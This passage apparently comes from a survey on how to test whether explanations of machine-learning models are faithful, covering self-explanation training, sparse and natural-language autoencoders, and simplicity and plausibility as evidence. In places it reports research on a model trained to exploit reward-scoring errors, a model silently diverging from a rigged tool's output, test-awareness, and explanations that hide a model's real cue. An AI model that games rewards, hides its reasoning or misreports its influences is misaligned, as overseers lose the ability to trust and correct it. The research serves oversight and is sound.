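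Finally, NSG is an average, so like average fidelity it can be high even when an explanation misleads observers about one group. Suppose observers predict the bank's loan decisions with 80% accuracy before they see the explanation "approves incomes above 40,000", and 97% afterwards. The NSG is 0.17 / 0.20 = 0.85, far above any of the averages for language models. But for applicants from the excluded postcode, accuracy might fall from 60% to 40%, giving an NSG of −0.20 / 0.40 = −0.50. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

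### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, developers can add a reward for them. Cheah and colleagues inserted a word or a biased hint into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the insertion in its explanation when it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out when it had not. A model could not earn a high reward by always mentioning the insertion, because the insertion did not change the answer in half of the training examples.

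They measured success by the correlation between influence and mention. Suppose the insertion changes the answer in 100 cases and has no effect in another 100. If the explanation mentions it in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the correlation is

(80 × 80 − 20 × 20) / (100 × 100) = 0.60

Training two models with 8 billion parameters each raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and it reached 0.691 on a dataset they had not trained on. Another form of training taught the models to answer fairly well when asked, yes or no, whether the insertion had changed their answer, but they still did not mention its influence in their explanations.

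The skill transferred poorly between inserted words and biased hints. The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Cheah and colleagues recorded only before training which insertions changed the answers. The models' answers may then have changed to fit those records, which would raise the correlations without making the explanations more honest.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model for reasoning text that helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. If a text failed, they had the model rewrite it to state directly what influenced its answer, which they found five times as efficient as trial and error. They scored hint detection by the geometric mean of two rates: how often a monitor reading the text recognised a real influence, and how often it correctly found none. For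 example, rates of 50% and 90% give a score of √(0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 67%.

Training raised this score by 35 points, but it improved predictions for more general changes, such as asking the same question about different things, by only 2 points. Its effect also did not carry over from hints that recommend an answer to hints that advise against one. These models had learned to report certain kinds of influence, which is useful for monitoring but much narrower than a general ability to explain themselves.

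Pres and colleagues reward consistency between a model's stated rules and its behaviour, which developers can improve by changing either one. When they trained only the explanations, another model that used the stated rules to predict refusals improved from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the model followed its stated rules more closely, and its failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. The bank could likewise mention the postcode exception in its explanation or remove the exception from its model.

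Training on a wider range of behaviour may help more than training on hints. Karvonen and colleagues taught models to predict whether specific edits to a prompt would change their own responses, using thousands of experiments on real conversations. This also improved their predictions about planted hints, which were not in the training data. The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that saw the same conversations. Training them to write open-ended explanations produced text that helped weaker models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones, because it included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

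It is also unclear whether training a model on one measure of faithfulness improves its results on others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared contextual measures, which test a model through its text, with parametric measures, which test it by changing its parameters. Training on a contextual measure improved parametric faithfulness in 40 of 48 combinations of model, measure, training method and dataset, but the size of the improvement varied widely. This suggests that the measures have something in common, and that developers should not test a model only on the measure used to train it.

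### Explanations that people can act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make better decisions and act effectively. A faithful description of a network's internal activity might be too technical for a loan applicant to use. An applicant told "Your income was too low" could try to earn more, but that will not help if they live in the excluded postcode. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore treat actionability as a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it.

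Researchers have suggested three uses for self-explanations. A language model could translate the output of other explanation methods into plain language, with checks that it has not added or omitted causes. It could present evidence for and against a decision and leave the choice to a person, for example by listing the findings that support or contradict a diagnosis. Several models could also argue for different views to broaden a group's discussion.

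Different uses of an explanation require different kinds of faithfulness. To contest a decision or repair a model, people need to know what caused the output. A doctor weighing arguments about a diagnosis can check them against the patient's records, and a sound argument is useful even if it played no part in the model's answer. But people also find arguments for wrong answers persuasive, so an explanation can prompt action without improving the decision.

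Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they suggest measuring accuracy, time, workload and harmful decisions to overrule the model, with and without explanations. The loan applicant could test the explanation directly by making the change it suggests, reapplying and seeing whether the bank approves the loan.

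## Sparse and nameable features inside neural networks

A language model's account of its own reasons may leave out what its answer depended on, so some researchers examine the computation itself. Each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token in a text. Because nobody can tell what an activation means by looking at it, researchers try to rewrite it as a combination of a few named features, such as "legal language" or "words expressing kindness". A feature here is a pattern in the network's activity, not a part of the input. Such an explanation is simple if few features are active at once, and plausible if their names suit the text.

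### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are often hard to name because they react to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, so it stores each feature as a direction, a fixed pattern across many neurons, and different directions share the same neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths zⱼ, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dⱼ and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

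x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

(The full version also adds a constant.) Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes active features, where λ sets the penalty per unit of strength, much as it does in LIME's formula. Some newer designs instead limit the number of active features directly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In a typical setting, about 160 of these features were active at a time.

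The penalty introduces a preference for parsimony. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4). An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, which total 7. An autoencoder with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can also reconstruct it exactly, with a single strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

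Suppose that the first number represents a low income and the second a high debt, and that a bank's network uses them separately. If the two usually occur together in about this proportion, the autoencoder may learn one feature for both, and a reader might label it "risky applicant". The reconstruction is accurate and the label is sensible, but the network never combines the two.

### Scoring labels automatically

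Plausibility enters after training, when researchers try to sum up in a short label the texts that activate a feature. They call the feature interpretable if the label fits. Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models write the labels and test them. Korznikov and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Choose 200 features at random, leaving out those that almost never activate.
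2. For each feature, collect up to 15 passages that activate it most strongly.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short label for them, such as "math expressions".
4. Collect 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that do not.
5. Give a second GPT-4o-mini the label and the test passages, and have it predict which ones activate the feature.
6. Calculate the share of correct predictions.

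If the second model is right about 46 of the activating passages and 44 of the others, the score is 0.90. Guessing would give about 0.50.

The score measures how well the label describes the feature, but not whether the network uses the feature. In the bank example, "risky applicant" would score well because it predicts when the combined feature is active.

An inexact label can also get a high score. Suppose a feature activates only on passages about mortgages, but its label is "words about money". The label fits all 50 activating passages, and few random passages mention money, so the second model makes few mistakes. A passage about wages would reveal the error, but the test may not include one.

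Even an exact label may describe what activates a unit but not what the unit then does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the output "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

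### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If label scores measure what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, much like the randomisation tests for heatmaps. They trained autoencoders on the normal Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions. One version had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, one throughout and the other everywhere except in the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

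As a control, they also ran the trained models on meaningless input, replacing each token's vector with new random numbers every time the token occurred. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder, mainly by fuzzing, in which a language model receives a feature's label and passages with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. For the smallest model, the random versions got noticeably lower label scores than the trained one, and this gap was smaller for larger models.

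A random network can produce features with good labels because it still processes each token consistently. The token "bank" starts as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers transform that list in a fixed way. An autoencoder can then find a feature for "bank", and the label "the word bank" will accurately predict when that feature activates. The control removes this consistency, so it scores poorly. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve or even amplify structure already present in language, but they do not identify the exact mechanism.

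The entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens did separate the trained networks from the random ones. This entropy is zero if only one token activates the feature and higher if many do. In the trained networks it rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract, while in the random networks it tended to stay low. By this measure the untrained networks had the simpler features, so a preference for simplicity would have favoured the networks that had learned nothing. But high entropy alone is not a sign of learning, because the control had it too.

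### Known features and partly random autoencoders

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, then made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four autoencoder designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is R² applied to activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. They counted a true feature as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

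When all the true features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. It allows a fixed number of active features for every input, which Korznikov and colleagues think leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. The researchers' frequency formula implies that the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the activity without finding the rest. An auditor might be looking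 for one of the rare features, such as a response to a single postcode.

Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from Gemma-2-2B to compare normal autoencoders with three versions in which some parts stayed random. The table gives the explained variance for the JumpReLU design and the editing score for the BatchTopK design.

| Version | What stays random | Explained variance | Editing score |
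|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay near their random starting values | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The patterns that activate each feature | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Frozen decoder | The directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |

In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact in the model's output without changing others. For example, they replace some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still writes that Parisians speak French.

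Label scores were also close, at 0.87 for the soft-frozen version and 0.90 for the fully trained one. A probing test predicts a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a single feature. On this test, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.69 and the trained ones 0.72, where chance is 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by accident.

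The closest matches come from the mildest baseline, the soft-frozen one, which is far from fully random. Its directions can turn by up to 37 degrees from their starting values (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and its encoder learns without restriction. The stricter baselines did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7.

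### What the baselines rule out

The random baselines give reason to doubt that good scores on these tests show an autoencoder has found the features a network learned or uses. They do not show that any particular trained autoencoder's features are false. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders, and suggest that a new design should have to beat the baselines by a wide margin.

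Defenders of the method can also cite cases where training made a difference. Heap and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues in which label scores differed clearly between trained and random one-layer networks. In a study on chess, autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues add that a random network still performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe correctly. In that case, the mistake would be to assume that every feature with a good label reflects something the network learned.

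Another defence is that an imperfect tool can still be useful. Before either set of baselines appeared, Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, objected that replacing a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions badly damages its predictions. Bushnaq estimated that the model typically becomes only as good as one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate autoencoders properly, but guessed that they could be useful anyway. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind still lists autoencoders among its methods for generating hypotheses, and separately lists a need for methods to test those hypotheses. The team considers interpretability good at producing qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise.

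*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where features helped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature affected the answer, and found that a feature for "ends in 91", already active while the model read the question, had a stronger effect than one for "ends in 92". This is better evidence than a good label because it includes an estimate of what the feature did.

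Some researchers now doubt that autoencoders are needed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable, and include random directions among their comparisons. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Neurons have the advantage of being part of the original network, whereas an autoencoder's features may be products of the autoencoder's own training. But a short label for a neuron can still be wrong, like the one that missed "John".

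### Translating activity into text

Researchers can have a language model describe a whole activation in sentences, instead of labelling features one by one. They insert the activation into the describing model's processing, in place of a word, and ask what the activation contains. The answer is easy to read, but some of it may come from the describing model's broad knowledge of the world rather than from the activation.

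*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods. Patchscopes usually needs no extra training, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the describing model to answer questions about activations. For example, the target model read a text that mentioned a country, and the describing model had to name the country's currency. As a baseline, the researchers gave the describing model the original text and the question but no activations. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact when the target and describing models were copies of the same model.

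| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The baseline did at least as well without access to the target model's activations, so high accuracy on these questions does not show that a description reveals anything beyond the input. The methods may still use the activations, but this benchmark cannot establish whether they do.

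Li and colleagues then showed how a description could be correct without revealing what the target model has learned. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered the questions from that reconstruction alone. For most kinds of fact, these answers were about as accurate as LIT's. A describing model could therefore recover the word "Japan" from the activations and supply "yen" from its own training, even if the target model had never learned what currency Japan uses.

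A better test gives the two models different knowledge. If the describing model has learned where a person called Alice comes from and the target model has not, a faithful description of the target's activity should not contain that fact. When Li and colleagues created such mismatches, the describing models gave answers from their own knowledge. The descriptions reflected the target model's knowledge only when the two models had similar knowledge.

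### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained descriptions to carry information about the activation. In their natural language autoencoder, one language model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

The text takes the place of the feature strengths in a sparse autoencoder. Both models first learn from summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about as it reads a passage. Further training then raises the explained variance from about 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

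The formula does not require the text to be true, and many of its statements are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from summer 2026, reports that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about people or things in it and 24% of claims about details. In one case, the description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Readers can check such claims against the passage, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was thinking.

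Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used several indirect checks. They deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. They also paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two models were probably not communicating through a hidden code in the wording.

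Another check tested whether the described content affected the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's activity. The model often ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the intervention worked only about half the time. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone, but it supports only the claim about the rhyme, not everything else in the description.

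To test descriptions of beliefs that nobody can observe directly, the researchers changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed with it. The model's suspicion that it was being tested appeared in the descriptions more often during safety and capability tests than during ordinary use, and tended to appear less often when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. The direction of these changes makes sense, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates do not measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

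Researchers had AI agents investigate a model that another group had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. The training documents included a fictional Oxford study of these errors. The agents could find the cause of the behavior without seeing those documents when they used natural language autoencoders, in which a model describes activations in words. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, the describing model started as a copy of the model under investigation, so information about the study may have already been in its weights. This does not matter to an auditor who wants a lead, but it leaves unclear how much of the description came from the activation.

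*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the reconstruction formula more severely, using Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had Claude write false summaries for the first stage of training. The finished autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% after normal summaries, yet only 0.7% of its claims were true. Even after normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the later training. One likely reason reconstruction stayed good is that the descriptions still quoted the last token correctly, which carries most of the information the reconstructor needs. Although the experiment used one small model and few documents, and the larger Claude version was much more accurate, it shows that a description can support good reconstruction while being almost entirely false.

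Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trains a language model to write example texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model, instead of describing the direction. Anyone can check an example by running the other model on it and measuring the activation, so the first model's general knowledge cannot make a bad example pass. The examples activated 89% of sparse autoencoder features that Feng had held out of training. A reader still has to work out what the examples have in common, and may choose a plausible theme that is wrong.

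Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components and explaining how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that check only their written output may miss problems. Another is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Lindsey reports that translating a model's activity into text is more tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

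## When simplicity or plausibility counts as evidence

People who cannot inspect a model's computation often have to judge its explanation mainly by whether it is short and makes sense. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, implies that a property is evidence of fidelity only if faithful explanations have it more often than unfaithful ones.

Fidelity comes in degrees, but the arithmetic is easier if every explanation counts as either faithful or unfaithful. Let p be the probability that an explanation is faithful before anyone looks at it, a the share of faithful explanations that are plausible, and b the share of unfaithful explanations that are plausible. The probability that a plausible explanation is faithful is then

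p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

### Three cases from an even prior

Suppose that faithful and unfaithful explanations are equally common, so p is 0.5. The table uses invented rates for three situations.

| Situation | Plausible if faithful | Plausible if unfaithful | Chance that a plausible explanation is faithful | Chance that an implausible one is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, ordinary method | 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |
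| Every explanation optimised to convince | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Model known to use an accidental cue | 10% | 75% | 12% | 78% |

In the first situation, most faithful heatmaps of a dog photograph mark the dog, but so do most heatmaps that just trace outlines. A plausible heatmap therefore raises the probability of fidelity by only two percentage points. If developers optimise every explanation to convince, faithful and unfaithful heatmaps become equally likely to look plausible, so even a highly plausible heatmap is no evidence of fidelity. In the last situation, the auditor already knows that the model recognises dogs by the lawn. A faithful heatmap marks the lawn and looks wrong, while many unfaithful ones still mark the dog, so a plausible heatmap is evidence against fidelity.

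Plausibility would be strong evidence if unfaithful explanations usually looked wrong. Suppose half of all explanations were faithful, and 80% of the faithful ones looked plausible but only 5% of the unfaithful ones did. A plausible explanation would then have a 94% chance of being faithful. A method whose failures look like random noise might come close to these rates. But researchers can estimate the rates only if they have another way to tell which explanations are faithful.

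Real rates probably vary a great deal. *LExT* (2025) compares language models' explanations of their answers to medical questions. Llama and Gemma did well on both plausibility and faithfulness, Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both, and MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral wrote highly plausible explanations that were less faithful. Both of the faithful models and two of the four less faithful ones therefore gave plausible explanations. This makes plausible explanations twice as common among the faithful models, although six models are far too few for a dependable figure.

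A better model does not guarantee more faithful explanations either. In the clothing experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues, one training method could make classifiers rely more on the garment and perform better without the planted shortcuts, while the fidelity of their heatmaps fell.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly requires that a check on an explanation be able to refute it. In the case shown in the table's second row, a plausibility check does not meet this requirement, because unfaithful explanations pass as often as faithful ones.

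### Occam's razor and explanatory virtues

The case for simplicity is older and stronger than the case for plausibility. Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest of several theories that fit the facts equally well, and probability theory offers a justification for it. Suppose a simple theory of a bank's model predicts exactly how the model will decide ten applications, while another theory has so many adjustable exceptions that it fits all 1,024 possible patterns of approval and refusal equally well. If the simple theory's prediction comes true, that theory gave the observed pattern a probability of 1, while the flexible theory gave it 1/1,024. The evidence then favours the simple theory by 1,024 to 1, because only the simple theory made a prediction that could have been wrong.

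Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply such ideas to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts cause its outputs. They want a principled way to choose between rival explanations. They cite a case in which two groups studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that seemed valid but contradicted each other.

They distinguish explanatory virtues, which reliably indicate that an explanation is true, from explanatory values, which are the properties researchers prefer in practice. They consider three virtues most important: simplicity, fruitfulness (success in predicting new observations), and being hard to vary (no small edit would improve the explanation). Their argument that these properties indicate truth comes from the philosophy of science, and they did not test it on networks whose mechanisms were already known.

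Even in this framework, simplicity counts only once an explanation is valid, meaning it describes the model itself, refers to real parts of it, traces a causal chain and makes predictions that could turn out false. A heatmap that merely looks sensible would not qualify, however compact it was.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate three measures of simplicity that can rank explanations differently. Their "parsimony" is the number of things an explanation refers to, "conciseness" is its length in bits, and "complexity" is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They prefer the last two, because a count treats a very complicated object and a very simple one alike. They cite work on sparse autoencoders in which researchers replaced the count of active features with description length. This change gave the researchers a principled way to choose the number of features and stopped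 the autoencoder from splitting features unnecessarily. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question.

### Counting the cost of errors

Minimum description length turns Occam's razor into a calculation. It adds the length of a rule to the length of a list of everything the rule gets wrong:

total length = bits for the rule + bits for the exceptions

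Suppose one rule takes 20 bits to state and 60 to list its exceptions, while another takes 35 bits to state and only 10 for its exceptions. The totals are 80 and 45, so the longer rule gives the shorter description. Each extra bit halves the odds, so counting only the rules would favour the first by 2¹⁵, or about 33,000 to 1. Including the exceptions favours the second by 2³⁵, or about 34 billion to 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's test of whether an explanation is hard to vary makes the same correction by subtracting complexity from the logarithm of accuracy.

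For the loan model, the rule "Approves incomes above 40,000" is wrong about 30 of the 1,000 applicants. There are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 people out of 1,000, so listing the right 30 takes about 191 bits. If the bank serves 1,000 postcodes, naming one takes about 10 bits, plus a few more to express "except in". The postcode exception therefore saves many times more bits than it adds, whereas a high enough penalty in LIME's formula would remove it.

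Choosing the shortest description can still miss the cause of a rare exception. If the income rule had been wrong about only one higher earner in the postcode, naming that person would take about 10 bits, slightly less than adding the postcode condition. The shorter description would then be the income rule with one unexplained error, even though the postcode was the cause. The result also depends on the language of the description, because in a language without postcodes the rule would have to list streets, which could take more bits than it saved.

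### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, test simplicity and accuracy together by turning explanations into mathematical proofs. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, although an empty proof, the shortest possible, guarantees nothing. The explanation allows the proof to skip calculations, but the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

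The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned a method that fits in one sentence: pay more attention to larger numbers, and copy the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied its attention by about 3.4. They then tried 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different extents. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy was 99.92%.

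| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention and copying | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst-case estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because they simplified the network in ways that departed from its real computation. The most relevant result for fidelity comes from proofs of similar length. Some of these replaced the network's full table of attention strengths with its single strongest pattern. Their guarantees came closer to the true accuracy in networks where this pattern was more dominant, which made the simplification more faithful. Even for the type of proof with the clearest trend, the pattern's dominance accounted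 for only about 41% of the variation.

A short proof with a strong guarantee is evidence that the explanation behind it is faithful, but shortness alone is not. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret. Gross and colleagues simplified three parts of a single-layer network separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless even though each simplification was nearly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

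### From theories of data to explanations of a model

A scientist with limited observations may need simplicity to choose between theories. Someone explaining a trained model can often compare two explanations by running the model on new inputs and looking for cases where their predictions differ. Preferring the simpler explanation is most useful for inputs that nobody has tried, and testing should replace that preference as soon as someone can try them.

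The preference also assumes that the model has a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect one: a network that works on new data must have learned regularities, and regularities allow compression. This reasoning applies to the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It does not apply to a network that has memorised shuffled labels, and it applies only partly to one that has learned a general rule with a cluster of exceptions. Gross and colleagues expect networks to contain components that look like noise to researchers and have no short explanation. Training rewards correct outputs, and a mechanism that is hard to describe can still produce them.

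Simplicity may also be evidence about the world rather than about the model. "People with incomes above 40,000 repay their loans" could be the best simple theory of borrowers even if "the model approves incomes above 40,000" is false, because the first claim has to fit repayments and the second has to fit the model's decisions. An explanation that captures a real pattern in the world can therefore be simple and sensible but still unfaithful to the model.

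An explanation's shortness is weak evidence if the method never returns long explanations. It is stronger evidence if the method could have returned a long one and the short explanation also predicts the model's outputs on new inputs.

An explanation's length is not evidence that it is unfaithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a "straightforward explanation", a complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. They accept it as valid because it is accurate, causal and testable. But they don't consider it a good explanation, because it compresses nothing and a reader learns little from it.

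### Is plausibility independent of fidelity?

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that plausibility cannot indicate transparency, by which it means fidelity. The argument uses a dependency diagram in which the model and the explanation method produce the explanation. A fidelity score compares the explanation with the model, and a plausibility score compares the explanation with what people expect. The explanation is the only connection between the two scores, so they are conditionally independent given the explanation, meaning that anyone who already has it learns nothing more about its fidelity from its plausibility score.

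The conclusion does not follow from the diagram. Suppose that 40 of 50 faithful explanations and 10 of 50 unfaithful ones are plausible. An auditor who knows only that an explanation is plausible should raise the probability that it is faithful from 50% to 80%. An auditor who has read the explanation may learn nothing more from its plausibility score, but only because they have already seen the features that make it plausible, and those features are still evidence. Whether plausibility is evidence of fidelity therefore depends on the rates in Bayes' formula, which are how often faithful and unfaithful explanations are plausible, and conditional independence does not settle it.

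The diagram may also omit a connection between human expectations and the model's reasons. Developers often train models on labels from people, so the two can have a common source. If experts grade tumours by their shape, a model trained on those grades may learn to use shape as well. The experts' expectations would then give some information about the model beyond what the explanation provides. This information is weak if the model could have learned to predict the same grades from an accidental cue.

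Jin and colleagues also assume that explanation methods have a satisfactory level of fidelity, because users take this for granted. They warn that the assumption often fails unless someone has tested it. When it holds, plausibility adds little evidence of fidelity. If the probability of fidelity is already 95%, finding the explanation plausible raises it only to 95.3%, using the rates in the first row of the table. Their case against plausibility therefore depends less on the independence argument than on the effects of plausibility, especially convincing explanations of wrong predictions.

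They advise against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods, especially in critical or large-scale uses, partly because of what the optimisation changes. If developers keep the explanation method fixed and train the model so that its explanations are more plausible, the model may learn to use features closer to those that people use. This can be worthwhile, but it improves the model and not the method. If developers keep the model fixed and choose the method with the most plausible explanations, they change only how the model's reasons are presented.

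Jin and colleagues would still measure plausibility as an intermediate step. To find out whether a method helps people detect bias, for example, researchers can calculate the correlation between the plausibility of its explanations and the model's use of a known biased feature. A useful method gives implausible explanations when the model uses that feature and plausible ones when it does not. They compare explanations to statistical tests, which should not favour the hypothesis that a model is fair or that its prediction is right.

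### The ethical objection

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, object to the pursuit of plausibility on ethical grounds. People explain things to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, among other purposes. Persuasion serves the explainer. Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's output wants to know how the model reached it, not to be convinced that it is right. Developers who optimise for plausibility thus pursue a goal that their readers do not share. Jacovi and Goldberg compare the difference between informing and persuading people when the model is wrong to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

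They illustrate this with an invented classifier in two parts. The first part selects words from a film review, and the second receives only those words and predicts whether the review is positive. Developers have trained the first part to select the words that people would mark as reasons. The review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The first part has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but people would rarely mark that word as a reason, so it selects "disappointed" instead. The second part then predicts "negative".

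The highlighted word is a faithful explanation in a narrow sense, because the second part of the classifier received only that word. But changing "Iran", which is not highlighted, to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. A fidelity test of the second part alone would miss this, so the test has to cover the whole classifier. A lie normally requires an intention to deceive, which a classifier need not have. The objection holds even without that intention, because the developers chose a reward that favours hiding the real cue.

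Plausibility may not rule out strange explanations, because readers can miss what is strange about them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that, for one method, another classifier could predict a model's verdicts on film reviews 69% of the time from the positions of the highlighted words alone, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions may therefore have carried part of the message, while readers would assume that only the words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to work the way readers assume, rather than highlights that are more convincing. They propose a classifier that first predicts from the whole text, then selects supporting words and verifies them.

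Their objection applies to training or choosing explanations for plausibility. Measuring plausibility afterwards, to learn how readers may react, does not create the same incentive.

### The order of testing

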